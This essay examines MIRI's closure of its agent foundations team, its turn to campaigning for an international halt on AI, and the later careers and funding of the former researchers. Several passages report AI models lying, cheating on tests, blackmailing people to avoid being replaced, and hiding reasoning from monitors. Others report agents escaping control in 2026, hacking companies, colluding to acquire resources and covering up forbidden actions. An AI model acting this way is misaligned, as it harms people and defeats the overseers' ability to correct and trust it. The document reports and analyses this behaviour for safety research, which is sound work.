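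MIRI's senior leaders considered two ways of keeping a connection with the team. One was to give it a new focus, which MIRI did not describe. Thiergart's proposal to use agent foundations in support of regulation is an obvious candidate, but nothing in the announcement confirms it.

The other option was to make the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status. The team would have had restricted funding, meaning money set aside for its work alone, in an arrangement similar to MIRI's with the research group AI Impacts. MIRI gave no specific reason for rejecting either option, saying only that "parting ways made the most sense".

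Some readers of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the refusal of fiscal sponsorship harder to understand than the closure. One could see why agent foundations no longer suited an organisation that mostly campaigns for a pause. But he said the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't want to sponsor research on problems that it thinks somebody has to solve.

A MIRI employee, apparently Rob Bensinger of the communications team, replied that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it was good on balance that such research existed. His answer explains why MIRI would not want to pay for the work itself. It explains less well why MIRI would not administer money that others gave for it, although sponsorship does take staff time and tie a charity's name to the group's work.

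Another reader first thought the decision "a really bad move" and drafted, but never published, an open letter arguing that the research should be ready in case AI systems could one day help to complete it. After talking with the team, he concluded that its members would be better off in an organisation devoted to their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas, than in one that had no hope for it. A third reader thought that separation would help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial positions and the researchers could approach funders who disagreed with its politics. These are decent arguments for independence, but MIRI parted with the team before it had a new home.

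### Demski's account

On 8 August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the agent foundations team as part of its change of strategy. He said he had been out of a job for a little over a month, which agrees with MIRI's date. His wording makes clear that MIRI made the decision, whereas the newsletter's phrase "parting ways" could suggest a mutual one.

Demski also said that engaging with the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. So the team knew its future was in question and had some chance to argue its case. MIRI's leaders were therefore probably already discussing whether to keep the team when Stewart wrote in April that MIRI was continuing to support technical research. His statement was true, since the team still existed and MIRI also funded other work, but a donor who read it would have had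 no reason to expect the closure two months later.

Several people inside MIRI, and others outside it, advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, which fits Bensinger's remark. At least some of the staff thought the work was worth doing, even though MIRI's leaders did not think it was worth their support.

### Support for Vanessa Kosoy

The June announcement about the team did not mention the outside researchers whom MIRI supported. The best known was Vanessa Kosoy, who lives in Israel and originated infra-Bayesianism. Her "learning-theoretic agenda" has the same goal as agent foundations but builds mainly on machine learning theory. She starts from AIXI and the standard theory of reinforcement learning and looks for what they leave out.

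Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that she began the research in her free time while working in the software industry. She posted her ideas on LessWrong, MIRI invited her to workshops, and eventually it offered to pay her. Later support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, let her work on alignment full time. She took no part in MIRI's turn to policy. She expected dangerous AI to be decades away, and thought theory was the best use of any extra time that policy might provide.

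Kosoy once told other forum users that, as a MIRI research associate, she received money from MIRI but was not an employee and knew nothing of its internal operations or secrets. Closing the staff team therefore did not necessarily end her support, and in May 2024 she still listed both MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund as supporters in her forum profile.

By April 2025 Kosoy had changed her profile to say that she was director of AI research at an organisation called ALTER. She named the Long-Term Future Fund as a supporter, but not MIRI. MIRI's support probably ended between the two versions, though it could have ended somewhat earlier if the first version was out of date.

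In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reported that she and her group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She listed MIRI as one of five funding sources and said its contribution had gone directly to her, not to the group. There is no public record of how much MIRI gave or when its payments stopped, and Kosoy did not say why they stopped. Her case doesn't show whether MIRI stopped paying all its other outside researchers.

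### Whether MIRI stopped all safety research

People sometimes describe these events as the end of all safety research at MIRI. One forum commenter wrote that MIRI "has stopped all funding of safety research" to focus on advocacy, and cited this as evidence that other technical approaches were hopeless too. The person he was arguing with disputed the conclusion but not the factual claim.

MIRI's statements contradict that claim. In June 2024, in the same reply about the closure, Bensinger wrote that MIRI "still sponsors some alignment research" and that he expected it to sponsor more directions in future. Another member of the communications team said in 2024 that MIRI's research included some alignment work, "though much less than before". In December, six months after the team had left, MIRI (2024) said that it continued "to support some AI alignment research efforts". The claim is even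 less accurate if "safety research" includes technical governance, where MIRI was adding staff.

The commenter was right, though, that MIRI's alignment research was shrinking. In the December statement, MIRI dated the start of the reduction to late 2020 and 2021, so the decline began more than three years before the closure. None of the three statements includes the name of a project or researcher, or a sum of money. The remaining alignment work may have been anything from a few small grants to a serious programme, though the phrase "much less than before" makes a large programme unlikely.

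By 2025 it was harder to find visible results that matched these general assurances. Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee told prospective donors that funding MIRI had led to alignment publications "in the past". As more recent results, he listed the technical governance team's work and a book for the general public. These were examples of what donations had produced, so they don't rule out continuing grants for alignment research, but he did not offer such research as a reason to give.

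## The argument for seeking a halt before funding research

MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations because of a wider argument about how humanity might survive superintelligence, which ranks research of almost every kind below getting the world to stop. MIRI published this reasoning in January 2024, in the strategy update by Bourgon. He did not write it as a formal argument, but it comes down to five claims:

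1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. If anyone builds it with anything like present understanding, it will probably kill everyone.
3. Alignment research is very unlikely to be ready in time to prevent this.
4. In 2023 the public and officials took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected.
5. An international halt, though unlikely, is therefore the best remaining chance.

Many people who reject MIRI's strategy agree that superintelligence may come soon and could be deadly. They mostly disagree with MIRI about how much research can achieve in the time left.

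### How soon

In the fall of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on how soon they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher who said 52.

MIRI has continued to forecast short timelines for advanced AI. In *The Problem* (2024), a longer statement of its case that it revised in December 2025, MIRI did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. In October 2026 Soares said humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

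The 2023 poll was about AGI, so MIRI also needs a reason to expect superintelligence to follow quickly. It points out that computers have seldom stayed at human level for long. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, because a wider birth canal would eventually interfere with walking.

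Go is a favourable example for MIRI because its rules determine who has won, whereas researchers often wait years to find out whether an idea was good. AI might therefore stay at roughly human level for longer in research than it did in Go, and people who hope to use roughly human-level AI to solve alignment are counting on that period.

If Kosoy is right that dangerous AI is decades away, there is much more time for theory. MIRI's case requires only a serious chance of short timelines, not certainty that she is wrong, and that chance is easier to defend now than it was in 2023. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not.

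### Whether it would kill everyone

MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals of its own, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that people could not survive competing with it. MIRI says that if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

An obvious objection is that developers are getting better at making AI systems behave. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved*. He relies mainly on automated auditing, in which one AI model puts another in a tempting situation, such as facing shutdown unless it harms someone, and a third judges what it does. Early in 2025 the results worried him, because several leading models lied or cheated on tests and most would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. By the end of the year, models from Anthropic,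 OpenAI and Google all did much better. A modest amount of extra training brought the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour in Anthropic's newer models to "essentially 0".

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned. He is much less reassured by this, because he thinks developers have not yet met the problems that would make alignment hard. People can still read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was wrong. The misaligned models so far have been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their bad intentions. Companies have done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where a model does better by gathering money and influence.

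Early in 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that training on such long tasks would cause a catastrophic problem. He gave 10–15% to training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character in the model, and 5–10% to the initial training on text alone, which he has since cut to 1–5%. Even if the three problems never overlapped, the 2024 estimates would add up to at most 50%. These estimates are frightening coming from someone at a leading AI company, but a person could accept them and still think MIRI is far too confident.

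Leike's evidence looks weaker after the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents were far from threatening everyone's life, but they show that a model can do very well on one test of misbehaviour and still misbehave seriously elsewhere. The agents' resource-seeking is also what MIRI expects from capable systems with the wrong goals.

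### Whether research could be ready in time

In January 2024 MIRI judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It thought most researchers were either working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty or assuming that difficulty away. In the comments, someone who appears to be a MIRI employee wrote that he was comfortable relying on the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time". Without that premise, he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

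One reader of the update thought MIRI was giving up on basic research too early. He estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. He compared them to the physicists of the late 19th century, who spent decades looking for the ether. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but could not give up the old notions of space and time, which Einstein then abandoned. A field can look stuck until shortly before someone solves its problem. The reader suspected MIRI of assuming that its own framing of alignment was correct, and concluding from its lack of progress that nobody else would succeed either.

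He is right that so few attempts are weak evidence that a problem is insoluble. But examples like Einstein come from problems that somebody did solve, and mathematicians and physicists have worked on other problems for a century or more without success. MIRI's argument requires only that a breakthrough is unlikely within the next decade or so. MIRI did not rule one out, and expected any breakthrough to come from an unexpected direction.

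A newer objection is that AI could do the research. Leike accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but thinks people only need an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. He considers this much easier, because human researchers can follow the system's work in their own field. He reasons that if people could eventually solve the problem, so could the system. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, likewise argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of the experimental work, including testing ways to evaluate and supervise AI.

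Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* provides some evidence about how well this works. Nine AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, which resembles the problem people will face when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

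In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) went on to address ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on a small open model, and share the result with the others. The agents could not have the small model imitate a stronger one.

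Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

> gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, if a method raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test where 1 is perfect, it closed 75% of the gap (0.3/0.4). Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the results of the three to five tests for each kind of misbehaviour, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

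Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The 28 people in the study had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best human proposal on deception was also much better than the average. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, and the agents did no better when they started with a human idea.

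The experiment closest to Leike's plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Alignment research can now move very fast when researchers can measure the problem. MIRI is worried about problems that researchers can't measure, and Chen and colleagues are cautious about these too. Their agents needed a test to work on, and nobody has tests for failures that are new or extremely rare. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which makes experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, which developers can measure more easily.

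*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. The agents produce a convincing but flawed argument that the next system is safe, and neither they nor the people checking them notice the flaw. The developers then go ahead, believing they have succeeded, whereas if the agents had found no solution, the developers would know it. One reason to expect such mistakes, given by a reader of Leike's essay, is that copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, while human scientists err in different ways and correct each other. The agents in the August study did propose similar methods. In the case of flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

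Researchers also don't know how far good behaviour spreads beyond the situations a model has trained on. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model on dilemmas resembling a particular test improved its score on that test, but not on separate audits. The training therefore mostly made the remaining problem harder to see. Other training did carry over, including training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act) and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Chen and colleagues likewise found that methods developed against several tests carried over, while those developed against only one did not. Researchers therefore seem able to reduce poor generalization.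 But they learned this by checking the models' behaviour after training, and they may not be able to do that with a superintelligence.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a problem for Leike's plan, which assumes that people can follow an automated researcher's work. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic was fairly confident that they had caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show in its reasoning, but this may not be true of later models.

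Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan" but doesn't think people can leave the hard parts to AI. They have to align the automated researcher first and understand the problems well enough to judge its work, and a race between companies may leave it too little time. That seems about right. The 2026 results are a good reason to be less sure than MIRI was in January 2024 that research will come too late, but most of the progress has been on a kind of problem that MIRI never considered the main one.

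### A more receptive public

Until 2023 MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution than in an enforceable international agreement, which it considered very hard to achieve. It changed its mind partly because it lost hope in the technical solution, and partly because of how people reacted that year. Besides the attention to Yudkowsky's interview and article, it cited public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a forum on AI at the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

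Politicians can ask such questions without being willing to stop an industry. A commenter in the forum thread about the team's closure thought governments would act only after a "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to frighten everyone but not to end civilisation. He doubted that campaigning would matter much in that case, since the disaster itself would convince people.

MIRI had partly answered this in January. Even if officials were not ready to act, it thought that after a major disaster they might build on precedents and preparations from this period. Frightened governments could respond to AI in many ways, some of them useless, so having a workable plan ready would help. This is a good argument for preparing the plan, but a weaker one for trying to persuade the public beforehand.

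### Why a long shot comes first

MIRI did not claim that a halt was likely. It wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of had an even smaller chance. A simple model helps to show what this comparison depends on. Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *r*<sub>1</sub> the chance of solving alignment if there is one, and *r*<sub>0</sub> the chance of solving it if there isn't. If humanity survives only by solving alignment, then:

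> chance of survival = *h* · *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *h*) · *r*<sub>0</sub>

The numbers here are illustrative and are not MIRI's. Suppose *h* is 5%, *r*<sub>1</sub> is 50% and *r*<sub>0</sub> is 1%. The chance of survival is then 2.5% + 0.95%, or 3.45%. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of survival rises when any one quantity rises by a point, for these numbers and for a more hopeful view of research in which *r*<sub>0</sub> is 25%.

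| One more point on | If *r*<sub>0</sub> is 1% | If *r*<sub>0</sub> is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| *h*, the chance of a halt | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| *r*<sub>1</sub>, success with a halt | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *r*<sub>0</sub>, success without a halt | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Even on the pessimistic numbers, raising *r*<sub>0</sub> by a point is worth almost twice as much as raising *h* by a point. MIRI's ranking therefore makes sense only if a year of campaigning adds more than about twice as many points to *h* as a year of research adds to *r*<sub>0</sub>. MIRI's leaders thought they could do almost nothing to raise *r*<sub>0</sub>. People who are impressed by automated research may think *r*<sub>0</sub> is already rising and that good work could raise it further. The main disagreement is about whether research can raise *r*<sub>0</sub> in time.

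Someone can want a halt without sharing MIRI's pessimism about research. Each percentage point added to *h* raises the chance of success by *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub> points, so the benefit depends on how much a halt would improve the odds. One commenter on the January update had argued with MIRI since 2011, when he thought it was overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly. He now thought it was probably overconfident that alignment was hard, but he still put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, and said that this and his other worries were "more than enough to justify something like an AI pause". If *r*<sub>0</sub> is 50% and a halt would raise the chance of success to 90%, each point added to *h* raises the overall chance by 0.4 points, nearly as much as in the pessimistic case.

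The same commenter warned that if MIRI turned out to be wrong, it could discredit everyone who had called for a pause. Another said that alignment research might seem to make progress, whether or not the progress was real, and that people would then stop listening to MIRI on anything else. MIRI's defenders in the thread replied that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong.

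The model also treats *h* and *r*<sub>0</sub> as independent, but some ways of pursuing a halt could make research less likely to succeed without one. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares a global pause, which he calls Plan A, with a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, if the race can't be stopped, the leading companies that care about alignment would pause together for as long as their lead lasts, perhaps two or six months, and use very advanced AI to help with alignment research. Alexander calls this dangerous but can't think of a better plan without a global pause. He supports working towards Plan A, but objects to demands that safety-minded companies stop alone or that their employees quit, because he thinks this would wreck Plan C while making Plan A little or no more likely. On the pessimistic numbers above, losing slightly more than half a point on *r*<sub>0</sub> cancels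 a one-point gain in *h*. His criticism does not apply directly to MIRI's main demand, an international halt that binds everyone.

Thiergart wanted MIRI to keep a strong focus on research, because what an organisation can achieve also depends on what it is good at. Her dissenting footnote to the January update gives only the name "Lisa", but Lisa Thiergart is the only Lisa thanked in the acknowledgements. She wanted MIRI to turn its research towards regulation, hire more people for experimental work, and make technical arguments to regulators, government science advisers and AI companies instead of philosophical arguments to the public. She also wanted it to help work out how regulators could use measurements of AI systems to set safety standards, partly so that this knowledge would not come only from the companies.

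Much of what she proposed would have made good regulation more likely, so in the model's terms she was often suggesting a different way to raise *h*. Her dissent supports the agent foundations team less than it first appears to, although she did want to draw on the team's experience. The technical governance team, which she helped to start, was closer to what she had in mind.

### What the time would be for

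A halt does little good unless people use the time well, and readers challenged MIRI on this when it parted with the team. One reader saw little point in delaying superintelligence by a year if nobody did useful alignment research in that time. He thought the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights. He thought putting everything into a halt made sense only if the halt would be nearly complete and indefinite, and he saw no clear way to achieve that.

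Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI now mainly aimed to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation, in case this helped somebody find a better idea. He said it was also "pretty open" to other projects, whether or not they were alignment research, and whether they would pay off with or without a pause. They would have to be promising and suit MIRI, or be unlikely to happen elsewhere. Bensinger had not named any alignment work that might qualify when another reader asked what sort would.

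MIRI can be defended better with the model than with the argument he gave. With *h* at 5%, raising *r*<sub>1</sub> by one percentage point adds only 0.05 points to the chance of survival, so it is reasonable to secure the halt first and plan the research later. But this reasoning applies only to research that is useless without a halt. Work that raised both *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> by a point would add a full point, and a good basic theory of agency might do that. One of the critics also argued that whoever does the research during a halt should inherit as much earlier work as possible.

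Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a halt differently. According to a footnote in the January update, both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". In their view, people should first make themselves more intelligent, for instance by "uploading", which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. The smarter people could then work out alignment. This helps explain why MIRI's leaders could want a long halt without being eager to fund today's researchers to work on alignment during it.

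Soares also preferred enhancement because its risks are far lower and its success is easier to recognise. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so it wants a halt to end eventually, but regulators may find it hard to tell when that is safe.

Readers disagreed about whether enhancing human intelligence could work in time. One expected that selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations would take decades or longer. He did not think gene editing would be possible within a few decades, because thousands of genes affect intelligence. He thought the same of uploading, because brain scanning is not nearly detailed enough. Another reader replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though probably an adult's by much less. Each variant has a small effect, but gene editing can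 change many. Even if he is right, the embryo would need around twenty years to grow into a researcher, so this approach requires a very long halt.

Uploading frightened some readers more than it attracted them. They feared that whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person running on it. An upload might also live through thousands of years while everyone else lived through a few, and modify itself until it became another superintelligence that people could not control. Someone else considered a copy that behaves like a human to be aligned "by definition".

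Several commenters asked why MIRI did not pay for enhancement if its leaders believed in it. MIRI's side replied that encouraging others to work on it would probably make more sense than working on it directly.

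## What became of the researchers and what the closure shows about their work

The agent foundations researchers had no organisation to go to when they left MIRI. Those whose later work is public have mostly continued the same research, and several have found funding for it. They have not regrouped in one place.

### Demski's turn to open research

By August 2024 Demski had not found a grant. He set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pledge money each month, because he would rather live on money from people who valued his work than keep justifying it in grant applications. Readers told him that he would need hundreds of backers at his highest tier to earn a salary and that he should add higher tiers, and one person promptly signed up at $500.

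Demski also wanted to work more openly. He still thought some research should be secret, mainly work that could make AI more dangerous, but MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on secrecy. The idea had always been that "if we came up with something sufficiently good, something would happen", but he was never sure what. He also thought secrecy slowed research down by depriving it of feedback. Soares, by contrast, had defended it in 2018 partly because his researchers thought more freely in private.

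By January 2026 Demski had secured funding for 2025 and 2026, as he reported in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026). He had led four mentees through a project at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, and two of them became his coauthors on *Understanding Trust*. He recorded most of their meetings for the public, but only two videos were online because he disliked listening to himself. In November 2025 he published a post every day.

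He also wrote a second paper on trust, which he considered an incremental improvement. The first paper had treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. This is more realistic for an agent that is part of its world, since a robot walking along a ledge could fall and damage its processor.

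Most of Demski's hope for 2026 came from a theory by another MIRI researcher, Sam Eisenstat. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) describes it as an account of how to posit latent variables, the things a mind assumes but does not observe directly, such as the illness behind a patient's symptoms. Demski hopes the theory will help researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in terms that still apply after an agent changes its basic picture of the world. The agent that wanted to make diamond needed a goal that would still apply after the same kind of change.

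### Those who stayed, and those who are harder to trace

Eisenstat seems to have stayed at MIRI. In spring 2026, MIRI's *Team* page still listed him under "Research", along with Benya Fallenstein, who co-wrote the original agent foundations agenda. His staff profile, *Sam Eisenstat*, lists his subject as the foundations of reasoning and agency.

Grant records support the staff page, which could have been out of date. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's research in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists half as going through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a charity that also receives money for many other projects in the round. The fund's earlier *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* also lists MIRI as a receiving charity for his work.

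MIRI was willing to receive outside money for Eisenstat's agent foundations work, though it had decided against a similar arrangement for the team. It may not have counted him as a member of the team, since its announcement named only Garrabrant. Even so, his case makes it less likely that MIRI objected in principle to hosting such research.

MIRI said Garrabrant, the team's best-known member, would continue as an independent researcher, but there is little public information about what he has done since.

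At least one person moved from MIRI's campaign into theory. A former manager of its communications team, apparently Gretta Duleba, began full-time alignment research in January 2026 and left MIRI on good terms. She works with the independent researcher John Wentworth on natural abstractions, a theory of concepts with aims similar to Eisenstat's. When a reader was surprised to hear that MIRI still did technical alignment research, she replied that MIRI had never stopped. Asked how many full-time researchers this involved, she said it wasn't for her to answer. In *Research*, as it stood in November 2026, MIRI calls this work "a fairly small part of our activities".

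### AFFINE

One of the readers who welcomed the separation in 2024 was helping the team's members find a charity to receive their money. He hoped for an umbrella organisation that would host individuals at first and might later become a team, though the members had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another reader thought they should aim to explore and not try too hard to agree, though it would be a good sign if their work converged by itself.

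The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. In 2025 the fund recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for "algorithm design". The total of $244,000 was less than 1% of the $34.3 million recommended in the round, and well below what Kosoy's small group had spent in a year.

Soares and Bourgon were two of the six evaluators on the fund's main track, which provided $43,000 of AFFINE's funding and $251,000 of Eisenstat's. The fund does not publish each evaluator's figures, and its process favours projects that excite at least one evaluator, so these amounts don't show what MIRI's leaders thought of the researchers they had let go.

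After the grants, someone involved in AFFINE wrote that it was still looking for the best model, and that individuals would probably apply for money separately for now. He hoped someone would start a more structured organisation or join AFFINE and turn it into a better home. Independence had let Demski set his own agenda and work in public, but it had not produced the institution its supporters wanted.

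In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar for thirty people, most with some scientific or technical training. Its 19 mentors included Demski and Kosoy. The organisers believe that nobody has yet stated the core problems of alignment satisfactorily. They think funders and training programmes make this worse by rewarding results that come within months, which pushes newcomers towards problems they can already express in the language of another science.

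The organisers therefore asked for no output, but the participants didn't believe them and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped when the organisers said outright that nobody should work on anything they could make much progress on in a month. Good mentors were scarce, so participants mostly taught each other, using an app where they listed the topics they could explain.

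On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. These are good scores for an event, but they don't show whether the seminar will lead to good research. The organisers wrote that they couldn't measure what they cared about most, how freely people had learned to think.

AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and would like to start a longer fellowship. Three organisers asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare. In the long term, they want a hub that creates and supports research organisations. Their request describes AFFINE simply as a seminar, so the name, first used for a way to fund former MIRI researchers, now seems to refer mainly to a programme for training new ones.

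### Kosoy's group

Kosoy's Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL, has more secure funding. It began under ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy, and by mid-2025 ALTER described it as a separate organisation. Kosoy sought donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund to hire a third researcher alongside herself and Alex Appel, but raised nothing. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 in 2025, and in mid-2026 ALTER reported that CORAL had support until about the end of 2027.

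That support comes from Open Philanthropy and from two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, draws on Kosoy's work for an open question about mathematical guarantees for agents. Existing guarantees often apply to idealised reasoners, like AIXI, that no computer could run. AISI asks for a way of expressing hypotheses about the world that favours simple ones but still lets an agent find the best plan in a feasible amount of time, and it gives two of Kosoy's constructions as examples of where to look.

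CORAL's own research has three main strands. The first is about how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is built from reusable parts, which might also explain why deep learning generalises so well. The second is about agents that reason about their own thinking and have to avoid "traps", dangerous events that they cannot reverse and so cannot safely learn about by trial and error. The third applies infra-Bayesianism to situations with several agents, where an agent may have no hypothesis that correctly describes others as complex as itself. The usual theory of learning guarantees very little in that case.

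In 2025 Appel presented a paper at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in the field, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* was due to publish one by Kosoy, based on her master's thesis. Specialists outside the alignment community had therefore judged some of the group's mathematics to be sound and interesting, though they weren't judging whether it will make AI safer.

The wider field is small but active. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews work on AI safety, lists ten papers from 2025 under agent foundations in *Theory*, plus four on tiling agents and six on Kosoy's agenda. The reviewers asked readers to report any omissions, and a count for one year can't show whether the field has grown or shrunk since MIRI closed its team.

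### What the closure is evidence of

MIRI's decision has at least three possible explanations: the research programme had failed, it had too little time to succeed, or it no longer suited an organisation devoted to advocacy. Only the first would give people deciding whether to fund or join this research a reason to think the ideas were bad.

The research was arguably a failure. Ten years after Soares and Fallenstein listed the problems, nobody had solved the main ones in a way that a developer could use. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the difficulty of trusting a successor, and in 2025 Demski was still looking for the right conditions for trust. But MIRI's leaders knew most of this by 2022, when they were still paying for the research, and they did not cite any new negative result in 2024.

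A potential donor asked which of MIRI's projects were successes and how MIRI could tell. The MIRI employee who called the team "a slam dunk at the time" replied that it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. He gave only his opinion, which is a weak answer to the second question, but his praise was selective, since he wrote off MIRI's big research push in the same reply. MIRI's website still presents logical induction as one of three examples of its alignment research.

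Even some sceptics don't call the work useless. One forum writer compared most agent foundations work to "mathematicians screwing around", but thought it healthy for a field to have some research of this kind. Logical induction is a real achievement by that standard, but the programme was far from reaching MIRI's own goal of understanding reasoning well enough to build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one.

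MIRI still says it closed the team because alignment research, both at MIRI and in the field at large, had gone too slowly and was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time". The work published since the closure gives little reason to think the team was close to finishing. But lack of time does not fully explain the closure, because Yudkowsky and Soares were already this pessimistic about alignment research in 2022. Before MIRI turned to policy, one of its employees wrote that none of its research directions seemed promising enough to concentrate on. He still thought they were worth funding, because alignment was so important and people knew so little about how to make progress, and he thought MIRI was as good a place as any to host them.

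By 2024 MIRI had another plan that its leaders thought more likely to work, so the change in priorities explains the timing of the closure better than the pessimism does. The closure doesn't show that theory and advocacy can't share an organisation, since MIRI has kept at least Eisenstat. AFFINE's organisers at first considered participants who wanted to work in governance or public communication "a bit of a bug" in a theory seminar. Those participants later told them the seminar had been much more useful than events designed for governance, and AFFINE now plans to invite such people deliberately.

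The last two readings are most likely both right, and MIRI's leaders closed the team because they had little hope that it would finish in time and had found something they would rather do. The closure is therefore good evidence of what Soares and Yudkowsky believed about timelines and the value of campaigning, but it is very little evidence about the quality of the mathematics. Someone who expects AGI later than they do has no reason to copy the decision.

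### Kosoy's criticism

In a forum comment, Kosoy wrote that MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. She herself believes that any serious attempt at alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents. She also thinks MIRI's extreme pessimism discourages people, who reason that if MIRI is right they are doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it is wrong.

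MIRI praised the team's work and said nothing about it as strong as "defeat", but the news could fairly be heard that way because MIRI was also saying that alignment research in general would come too late. The forum commenter who believed that MIRI had stopped funding all safety research drew the conclusion that worries her. Funders seem to have been less persuaded. Since the closure, AISI and Open Philanthropy have supported Kosoy's group, and Demski has found donors for his own work.

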